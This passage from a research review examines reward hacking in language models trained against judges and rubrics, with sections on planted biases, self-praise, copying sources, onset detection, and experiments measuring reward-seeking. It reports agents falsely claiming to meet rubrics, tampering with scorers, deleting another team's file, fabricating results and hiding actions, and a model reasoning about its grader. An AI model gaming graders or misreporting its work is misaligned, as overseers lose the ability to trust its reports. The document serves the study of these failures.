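The idea is plausible, but the developers' robustness check doesn't support it well. They repeated two settings, the words on HealthBench and the layout on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and measured the ratio over the first 30 steps and over the first 60. The layout had the higher ratio in five of the six comparisons, yet the policy always discovered the layout later. Perhaps the ratio is only comparable within a dataset. Ten of the 12 ratios were also below 1, so a policy can evidently find a feature that doesn't accompany good answers.

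A simpler explanation is how often the policy already produces the feature, which is one of the factors in Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a direct test without a judge. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a program gave it a hidden bonus for including one particular word, which was different in each run.

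| Word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

With 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps at first. That was often enough for the model to learn to use it, and by step 100 the word was in 47.7% of the stories and its share was still rising.

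The model also learned the exploit faster when the honest task was harder. In another set of runs, it wrote short texts under rules such as avoiding commas, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When it earned nothing for the visible task unless it followed every rule, half the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it earned partial credit for each of seven rules, this took 77 steps. This matches what Lyu and colleagues saw with hard maths questions, where honest attempts seldom earned a reward that could compete with the exploit's.

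### Self-praise without a planted bonus

Of CHERRL's biases, self-praise was the one the model was slowest to exploit on both datasets, but it also misleads judges without planted biases. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of training models to follow instructions, reports that a policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which won it undeserved credit from a rubric judge. Two extra criteria stopped this.

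What a policy learned before reinforcement learning affects how readily it finds this exploit. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*OPD Before RL*, 2026) prepared a policy in two ways and trained both versions against the same judge on science questions. One version imitated finished answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

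A text search of responses written after 600 steps of reinforcement learning flagged references to the rubric, or claims about the response's own correctness and form, in 75.2% of the first version's responses and 1.7% of the second's. In one case, the first version got full marks for saying that it had derived a formula and that "The response meets the rubric criteria", without giving the derivation. The second version wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

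Wang and colleagues then instructed the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and had it regrade the flagged responses. The first version's average score over all its responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. With that instruction, the judge could therefore recognise the missing content.

The two versions faced the same flaw in the same judge, so the difference must come from the policies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers already contained some claims of compliance, even though it was instructed not to mention the rubric. Reinforcement learning would then have amplified a pattern that the first version had copied from those answers.

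These responses are closer to what Cotra forecast than a curly bracket is, because they make false statements about the work. But the policy never saw the rubric during reinforcement learning, so it couldn't know whether it had met the criteria, though it could have noticed that a derivation was missing. Even then, copying a phrase that happened to earn reward would explain the behaviour, and the policy would need no concept of a judge to do that.

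### How fast a bias spreads

In CHERRL, a larger bonus made the policy start exploiting a bias sooner but had less effect on how fast the exploitation then spread. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout on VerInstruct. After that, the layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the bonus. The "feel free" closings spread from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps, and were noticeably slower only with the smallest bonus.

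The developers conclude that exploitation is limited by how hard the feature is to produce. This makes sense, since a policy can attach a stock phrase to almost any answer, whereas a three-part layout affects the whole response. GRPO may also contribute because it divides by the spread of rewards, so doubling the bonus does not double its effect.

### When a flaw goes unexploited

The policy did not learn to hack the judge in two of the eight settings. The biases toward a polite closing and a three-part layout each added the same 0.5 to the judge's reward on VerInstruct and HealthBench, but the policy exploited each one on only one of the two datasets, so the existence of the bias can't explain the difference.

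The developers think these features were too rare for the model to discover in time. Few responses to VerInstruct's instructions end with a polite closing, and few answers to complex medical questions have a rigid layout. They expect that a much longer run would have led to hacking, but they didn't try one. The slow rise of "Tuesday" suggests they may be right, in which case the two settings avoided hacking only because the run was too short.

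Prime Intellect lists three conditions for hacking to increase rapidly. The policy must sometimes produce the rewarded feature. Some responses in the same batch must have the feature and others must lack it, since otherwise no response gains an advantage from it. The honest task must not already supply most of the learning signal.

Some exploits are harder to find by chance than a particular word. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with automated verifiers that contained deliberate flaws of 26 kinds. A model could exploit some flaws just by including a certain comment in its code, but for others it had to work out from hints how the verifier computed its expected answers. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

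A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound, because it tests the grader only on the responses this policy produced to these prompts. A different starting model or a longer run may expose flaws that the first run did not.

### What a planted bias leaves out

Researchers can control a planted bonus in ways they can't control an ordinary judge's biases, so CHERRL is a good way to study what makes one bias easier to exploit than another. It is much less informative about how often or how soon policies exploit judges' natural biases. The planted bonus is worth half the clean score's range, and the second judge is meant to add it whenever the feature appears. A natural bias may add far less and affect only some responses.

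Natural errors also don't always have a feature that a program can count, and most of the ones Mahmoud and colleagues found were near misses.

Each of these CHERRL runs also has only one planted bias, whereas natural biases are usually entangled. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, subtracting a penalty for length from its reward. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. The model had switched from exploiting one bias to exploiting another, and the penalty would have looked successful if only length had been measured.

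### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onset is known in CHERRL, the paper also tests whether an AI agent can find it from the records of a training run. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, responses, step numbers and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus, and it isn't told which feature to look for. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected pattern occurs, and narrows down the step at which that frequency began to rise sharply.

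The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs with hacking. Most of the error came from the layout run, where the change was gradual and the agent's answer, step 383, still fell within the developers' range. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor that examined three responses at each of 16 fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

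The agent seems to detect hacking because it compares responses over time. A single response that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and it becomes suspicious only when nearly every response ends that way. An early version of the agent, which compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of one run, recognised the hacking but placed its onset at step 631 instead of 116.

The agent was better at finding when the responses had changed than at explaining why. In the run that rewarded polite closings, its estimate was only seven steps off, but it attributed the change to padding with commentary. With a different Qwen model, it dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but misidentified it as a formatting template.

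All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, which could be a serious problem in practice. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged whether individual transcripts of AI agents at work contained reward hacking. It missed 65% of the hacking cases and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. That task was different and provided no earlier checkpoints to compare, but the result shows how little a transcript can reveal on its own.

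The same kind of comparison has worked on a natural bias in a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. By November 2025, just after GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI found the cause months later by comparing training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

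The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, but the habit also spread to responses without it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and it had the same habit.

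## Research reports and agent work graded by a judge

Some of the worst faults in a research report can't be seen in its text, unlike the goblin habit, which OpenAI could trace by searching for a word. An AI agent that writes such a report searches the web, reads some of what it finds and presents its conclusions with citations. If it states that no large trial has tested a treatment, a judge that receives only the report can't tell whether the agent searched thoroughly or stopped after one search.

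Agents that analyse data or operate a computer raise the same difficulty. They produce files and a long record of actions, and usually finish with a summary of what they did. A judge rarely has the time, context window or tools to check everything, so it relies partly on the agent's summary. Cotra expected models to put effort into qualities that graders see and neglect those they don't, and a long task has far more qualities that graders don't see.

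### One score for a whole research task

Most open research agents learned from short questions with known answers. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on long, open-ended questions. They started from Qwen3-8B and had it imitate 16,000 research sessions written by GPT-5. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, on about 9,000 questions with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

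At each step in a session, the policy can write out reasoning, call a search tool, cite a source or write its answer. The session ends with the answer, and the judge scores only that. GRPO turns the score into a single advantage for the whole session. Training applies this advantage to all the text the policy wrote, but not to the text the search tools returned.

A pointless search that preceded a good report therefore gets the same reinforcement as the search that found the crucial paper. Over thousands of attempts, such accidents should mostly cancel out, as long as better research tends to produce higher-scoring reports. But training keeps reinforcing a habit that raises the score without improving the research.

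The rubric score resembles the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, with two differences:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k}$$

The judge gives each criterion $k$ a verdict $j_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Faults have negative weights $w_k$ that lower the score, so an empty report earns nothing for avoiding them. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for reporting the largest trial on a question, 2 for explaining why studies disagree and −2 for copying long passages. A report that does the first fully and the second partly scores (3 + 1)/5, or 0.8. If it also copies long passages, its score drops to 0.4.

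### Rubrics that change with the policy

A language model that writes a rubric from memory may not know the evidence that a good report should contain. Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search the web for each question first and write criteria based on what it found. During training, they also showed it the policy's latest responses, along with the search results behind them, and asked for new criteria. Some of the new criteria rewarded strengths or new information that the existing rubric ignored, and others penalised bad habits in the responses.

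DR Tulu gives copying as an example of a bad habit. The policy also earned a reward for citations that support its claims, and the surest way to support a claim is to repeat the source word for word. A new negative criterion can remove the advantage of copying soon after the habit appears, whereas someone writing a fixed rubric would have to anticipate it before training.

The researchers kept the list of new criteria short by dropping any on which all responses to a question got the same score, and keeping those on which scores varied most. This saves effort because GRPO learns only from score differences among responses to the same question. But the criterion against copying therefore has to take effect while some responses still don't copy. Once every response copies, all of them get the same penalty and the criterion is dropped. The method might also reward a bad habit if GPT-4.1 mistook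 it for a strength.

Over 2,500 steps, training with the changing rubrics raised the average score across several benchmarks by up to 2 points more than training with fixed rubrics based on a search. The advantage was modest but grew as training went on, so fixed rubrics may fall further behind in longer runs.

A separate comparison of fixed rubrics, each used for 500 steps on scientific questions only, shows how uneven the gains can be.

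| Rubrics | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

With all three kinds of rubric, the score rose sharply on ScholarQA, a test of scientific literature reviews that gives a lot of weight to citations, but mostly fell on other tests. The rubrics written from memory did best on ScholarQA and worst on HealthBench, so testing the policy only on ScholarQA would have made them look like the best choice.

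The full run used a wider range of questions and far more steps, and all four scores rose, taking the average from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's commercial research agent averaged 64.9. Shao and colleagues report that a higher training score did not always mean a higher score on these benchmarks, so they could not rely on the training score to pick the best checkpoint.

These benchmarks also use rubrics, written or checked by people, so a policy that has learned what rubric judges reward could score well on them without doing better research. The results on short factual questions are more reassuring because those questions have known answers. The average score on them rose from 58.0 to 61.3, although reinforcement learning had used only long-form questions. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, which requires finding information on websites, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. The policy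 had evidently learned something about searching as well as writing reports.

The judge's strength made little difference here, which is surprising given how badly weak judges did on medical rubrics. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the same model the policy had started from. After 1,000 steps the policy averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 in the run with the GPT models. Liu and colleagues saw some judges fail only after a similar number of steps, so a longer run might have shown a larger gap.

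### A model that grades its own writing

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, had the model judge its own responses on open-ended tasks instead of using an outside judge. The company's Kimi site gives writing a research report as the usual example of a task that can't be verified. According to the site, K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward.

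Judges tend to favour their own writing, so a critic that shares the policy's preferences could easily reinforce its faults. Moonshot tries to limit this by continuing to train the critic on tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that getting better at recognising correct mathematics will also make it better at judging essays. That transfer is plausible for reasoning errors, but practice on mathematics seems unlikely to teach a critic to notice a one-sided choice of sources.

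Some of K2's rubrics exist to prevent reward hacking. One rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. Another forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, a kind of self-praise that fooled rubric judges in other experiments. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

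Moonshot acknowledges that these rules may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they also discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics favour a single clear answer. This is a serious fault in a research report, because readers need to know which conclusions rest on weak evidence. A measure meant to prevent one kind of undeserved credit may have encouraged another, as with the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues studied.

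### Copying the sources

Copying from the retrieved documents earns a high score from any grader that checks only faithfulness, meaning whether those documents support the answer. A system asked whether a drug prevents migraines could quote a paragraph about how a trial recruited its patients. The answer would be perfectly faithful because the source supports every word, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the drug works.

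*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tests how a reward for faithfulness affects training. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that take about a paragraph to answer, the reward rose with every sentence the policy copied from the sources instead of writing itself. GRPO did little to correct this, because it assigns a single advantage to the whole answer and barely distinguishes a copied sentence from an original one that the sources support.

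The usual countermeasures changed the form of the hacking. A penalty for moving away from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but the policy's refusal rate more than doubled and its answers became shorter and less substantive. A direct penalty for copying made it decline most questions. Refusing is safe under such a reward because a refusal contains no unsupported claims.

The researchers then changed the reward to credit only sentences the model had written itself. Two judges compared whole answers from the different policies. They rated this policy about level with the original model and above every policy trained with the other rewards, none of which they preferred to the original. So copying did not fool the judges when they compared whole answers, and the problem lay in asking only whether the sources supported the text. The new reward prevented damage, but by this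 measure it did not improve on the original model's answers.

### Answers with little left to check

Policies also become terse when the reward comes from a model that checks claims. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to look up and answer medical questions, with several claim-checking models as graders. With a strong proprietary checker, the policy's answers became extremely short, then it avoided searching, and eventually its language broke down. A smaller classifier that gave a more moderate signal trained a better policy, whose answers scored 12% higher than the untrained model's on a standard measure of similarity to the reference answers.

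A likely reason is that every claim gives the checker something to reject. An answer with one safe claim is hard to fault, and an agent that makes only safe claims has little need to search. Rubric judges have the opposite effect and encourage the long answers that Mahmoud and colleagues saw. A developer who wants accurate and thorough reports needs both kinds of pressure, and the right balance is hard to find in advance. Ji and colleagues found that the same checker could be a moderate signal for one policy and a strong one for another, and that the second policy didn't collapse in the same way.

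### Dividing the work into parts that can be checked

Several groups have tried to reduce how much the grader has to take on trust. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) trains an agent to write reports on whether medical claims are true. Rewarding correct conclusions improved the agent's verdicts, but the reports also needed more detailed feedback. The researchers added rewards for its searches and for the amount and quality of its evidence, along with a rule that penalises it for inventing quotations from papers or reference numbers from the medical database PubMed.

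That rule needs no judgement, because a reference number either exists or doesn't. It removes one of the most obvious ways to deceive a reader, though the agent can still cite a real but irrelevant paper or leave out papers that disagree. Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the risks of research agents like theirs. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) breaks answers into small facts and checks these across sources. This increased the number of correct facts and improved how well the sources supported them.

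For agents that operate a computer, *OS-Themis* (2026) divides a task into milestones and has a language model verify each one. For example, an agent asked to email a colleague the latest budget must open the right file, attach it and send the message. The model that picks the milestones may omit one or make one too easy to pass, such as by accepting any attachment, so a second model reviews the list for gaps and lenient criteria. A judge then weighs the whole record and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The design is meant to wrongly accept fewer failed attempts, even though it wrongly rejects a few more successful ones. The researchers found that this tradeoff improves training.

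*AdaPRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that compete in data-science contests. The model that writes the rubrics must tie each criterion to evidence, either a passage in the record of the agent's actions or a particular file. It must also label the criteria that a grader can check from the files alone. For example, a grader can check whether a submission has a prediction for every row of the test data, and the agent's description of its work doesn't affect the result. The instructions forbid vague criteria such as "followed best practices."

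In all these designs, the judge grades what the easy checks don't cover. This includes whether the agent drew the right conclusion from its evidence and whether it looked hard enough for evidence against that conclusion, which are often what a reader most wants to know about a research report.

### How often current agents cheat

Training studies like these use small models, and developers publish little about the graders behind their commercial agents, but tests of finished models give some idea of the outcome. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, published on TechRadar on 6 December, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These results almost certainly come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan had launched five days earlier.

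Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. The figures below combine its published results with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
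| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance.

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary it shouldn't or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are actions in a software environment, and neither Gray Swan's summary nor Faisal's account indicates that a judge graded any of the work. The low rates are therefore good news about agents with tools, but they are weak evidence of whether the same models pad a research report or describe a search they never ran.

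Other recent tests share this limitation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity challenges in which success means finding a hidden string. Of the runs that succeeded, 37.1% involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Not counting those successes lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Warning the models in detail that cheating would count as failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found lower rates on multi-step tasks with tools, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The shortcuts it covers include skipping a verification step, which is closer to the kind of omission a judge of finished work would miss.

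OpenAI's evidence also points to improvement. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

The overview in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) likewise deals mostly with agents that exploit automated tests, for example by writing the expected answers into their code. This is partly because such exploits are easier to measure. An investigator can read the log to prove that an agent looked up a solution, but would need to have the research redone to prove that a report exaggerates.

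### Overstated work

An agent that stops cheating may still exaggerate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Such rates depend heavily on the scenarios, and Gray Swan's rates for the same two models were much lower.

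Many of the runs marked as cheating looked at first like mistakes by the graders, because Fable's explanations of its solutions seemed honest. But the explanations gave numbers that differed from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, even though it takes far fewer obvious shortcuts. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. In one environment, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour, so the low rates may not hold in ordinary use.

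We should expect this failure if training has penalised the cheating that developers can detect more heavily than false descriptions of the work, though peralice's results can't establish the cause. It is also the failure that matters most for judges, because a judge that sees only a written report can't compare the explanation with the code, the way peralice could.

Other investigators have found agents giving false accounts of their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. METR, an evaluation organisation, documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause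 investigations*, some had fabricated results and others had tried to hide what they had done. Faisal notes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

These incidents show that current agents can misreport what they did, which Cotra's forecast requires, but not that training with judges taught them to. An agent that has learned to exploit tests might hide the exploits simply because it has also learned that people disapprove. METR's count is a list of cases rather than a rate, so it can't be compared with Gray Swan's percentages.

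### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

How much this matters depends on how quickly developers move from grading AI's work with programs to grading it with judges during training. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, progress on verifiable tasks has not carried over well to open-ended ones.

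The results of Shao and colleagues give this some support. Search-R1 and ASearcher, two research agents that other groups had trained mainly on short questions, averaged only 14.9 and 10.3 on the four long-form benchmarks. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with a simple search step averaged 36.5. The agents did worse partly because their reports lacked citations, which greatly lowered their scores on ScholarQA, but they also did worse on the other three benchmarks. Training on short answers had apparently not taught them to write a good report, and it may have made them worse at it.

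A widening gap between models' performance on automatically checkable tasks and on open-ended ones gives developers a strong reason to train on open-ended tasks directly, since models have the most to gain there. The gap also makes this training harder, because judging a research report is itself an open-ended task, and a judge is likely to have the same weaknesses as the models it grades. A model that has become very good at finding exploits through training on tests may then be graded by a judge that has improved much less.

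Developers will therefore most likely add judges first where programs can check much of the work, as in data analysis or medical fact-checking. Business strategy and policy advice would come later, or would depend on graders that are easier to fool. Some of the shift has already happened. In 2025, Moonshot used self-grading for a model that it released publicly.

The size of the gap is uncertain because a person or a judge has to grade open-ended performance, and graders disagree. The two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached opposite conclusions about whether the same training had improved science answers. If judges overrate polished reports, the gap is wider than the scores suggest, and developers may believe they have closed it when they have mainly taught their models to write reports the judge prefers.

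## Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

A model may write reports its judge prefers because it picked up habits that happened to earn reward, or because it works out what the judge will reward and produces that. Cotra's forecast is about the second case, called reward-seeking. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether reinforcement learning produces it.

### A habit or a goal

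Cotra expected graders' systematic errors to favour models that pursue reward over models that try to do the task well. Variety in the training tasks strengthens the argument, because the single rule "find out what the grader wants and do that" works for every grader, including new ones, whereas a policy could otherwise learn a separate habit for each grader.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed the assumption that a network trained with reward will necessarily come to pursue it. Reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the network. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Even if the AI later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because thoughts about the button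 never led to a reward, so training never strengthened them.

Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. An agent that already cares about clearing rubbish would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would change what the agent cares about.

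That equality holds only while reward and good work coincide. Once a grader sometimes rewards bad work, a policy that aims at good work scores lower than one that aims at reward. But Turner's account can also explain this case, because training may simply reinforce the particular exploit. Most of the exploits in earlier sections, such as answering "{" or saying goodbye in every message, seem to fit this explanation.

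Turner also named two conditions that might change the conclusion, and both describe how developers train models today. The first is a broad range of tasks, because training could reinforce thoughts about reward on every task but each specialised habit only on its own task. The second is that a language model has already read a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, which Turner had not yet tried to analyse. By Turner's own reasoning, an agent most directly comes to pursue reward if it already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, which training can then reinforce. A model that has read about graders can do this from the start. Turner has since accepted this argument and thinks models are more likely to pursue reward than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a model's main goal.

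The dispute is therefore largely about how strongly training reinforces such thoughts in practice. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments to settle when this is true.

### Why good behaviour can't settle it

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure directly how far models act on what they believe a grader rewards (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They treat this reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and a model may seek reward in some kinds of task and not in others. They count as graders those used in training, those used in tests, and monitors that watch the model after release.

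If the grader rewards honest work, a model that values honesty and a reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval, will both work honestly and earn the same reward. Developers therefore can't tell them apart by their behaviour, and training can't penalise the reward-seeker. Developers usually correct a wrongly learned goal by adding examples in which pursuing it leads to bad results, but a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants does well on those examples too.

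A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is acting on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4 after reasoning about the grader. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of their transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts the reasoning didn't show why the model took that action.

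Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because capable models often suspect they are being tested. In one transcript, a model looked loyal to users because it sided with them against the grader's stated preference, but it explained that graders would reward this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, calls such experiments "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement.

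### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's background knowledge through synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where some false claim is true, and researchers continue another model's ordinary text-prediction training on them. Their documents, which included company style guides, training manuals and staff meeting transcripts, described what OpenAI's automatic code grader rewarded and what some other party preferred. None described an AI model acting on this information, because the trained model might then have simply imitated that behavior.

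The preferences concerned three choices of programming style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop, whether to write text in single or double quotes, and whether a program should handle its errors or stop when one occurs. The other party was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should have little influence on the model, an invented EU law.

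In early experiments, the researchers taught each model only one party's preference, but a model could follow that preference while trying to please someone else. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote them. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and the other party opposite preferences, so the model could not satisfy both.

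They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped between them. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half for each party, with nearly equal amounts of text. For a style $f$, its opposite $\neg f$, the grader $G$ and the other party $D$, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often style $f$ appears in the work of the copy that learned that the grader rewards $f$ and the other party prefers the opposite. The second is the same rate for the copy that learned the reverse.

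Suppose, for example, that one copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and it writes comprehensions in 70% of its programs. The other copy learns the reverse and writes them in 30%. The grader gap is 70 − 30, or 40 percentage points, so the model tends to side with the grader. If it had sided with users equally often, the rates would be swapped and the gap would be −40. If the model wrote comprehensions 70% of the time out of habit, both copies would do so and the gap would be zero.

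When a style is already almost universal, its rate can't rise much further, so a gap in percentage points can understate a strong effect. For averages across styles, the researchers therefore convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. A rise from 90% to 99% is a change of 2.4 on that scale, compared with only 0.36 for a rise from 50% to 59%.

### Models whose aims were known in advance

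The measure is useful only if it identifies whom a model is trying to please. To test whether it does, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On 100 short Python problems, each version sided most with the party it had learned to please. When the researchers set the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points for comprehensions.

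The version trained to please users did less well on three other sets of coding tasks, where on average it sided slightly with the grader against users. The researchers attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its aim less thoroughly than the others. When asked whom it tried to please, it named users 82% of the time, while the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership named them 99% and 94% of the time. Training had still moved it towards users on all four sets of tasks.

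These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The result would look much the same if the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users. Changes in the gap are therefore better evidence than its size, because a fixed imbalance in the documents would affect a model's results both before and after training.

Two models from outside the project provided a test of such a change. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on programming problems, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The grader gap for comprehensions on the short Python problems, averaged over the three other parties, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had the impression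 that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly, which fits this difference.

The rise from 33 to 86 points is hard to explain by a habit of editing test files alone. The synthetic documents contained nothing about editing them, and such a habit would not change how a model builds lists. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general. The result was less consistent in Kimi K2.5. On one of the other sets of tasks, its gap did not grow with the reward-hacking training, though the estimates there were very uncertain.

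### Siding with the grader during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

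The average grader gap against every other party, taken over the 14 sets, trended upwards from the early to the late checkpoint. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding that tempts the model to break a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
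| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises for an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
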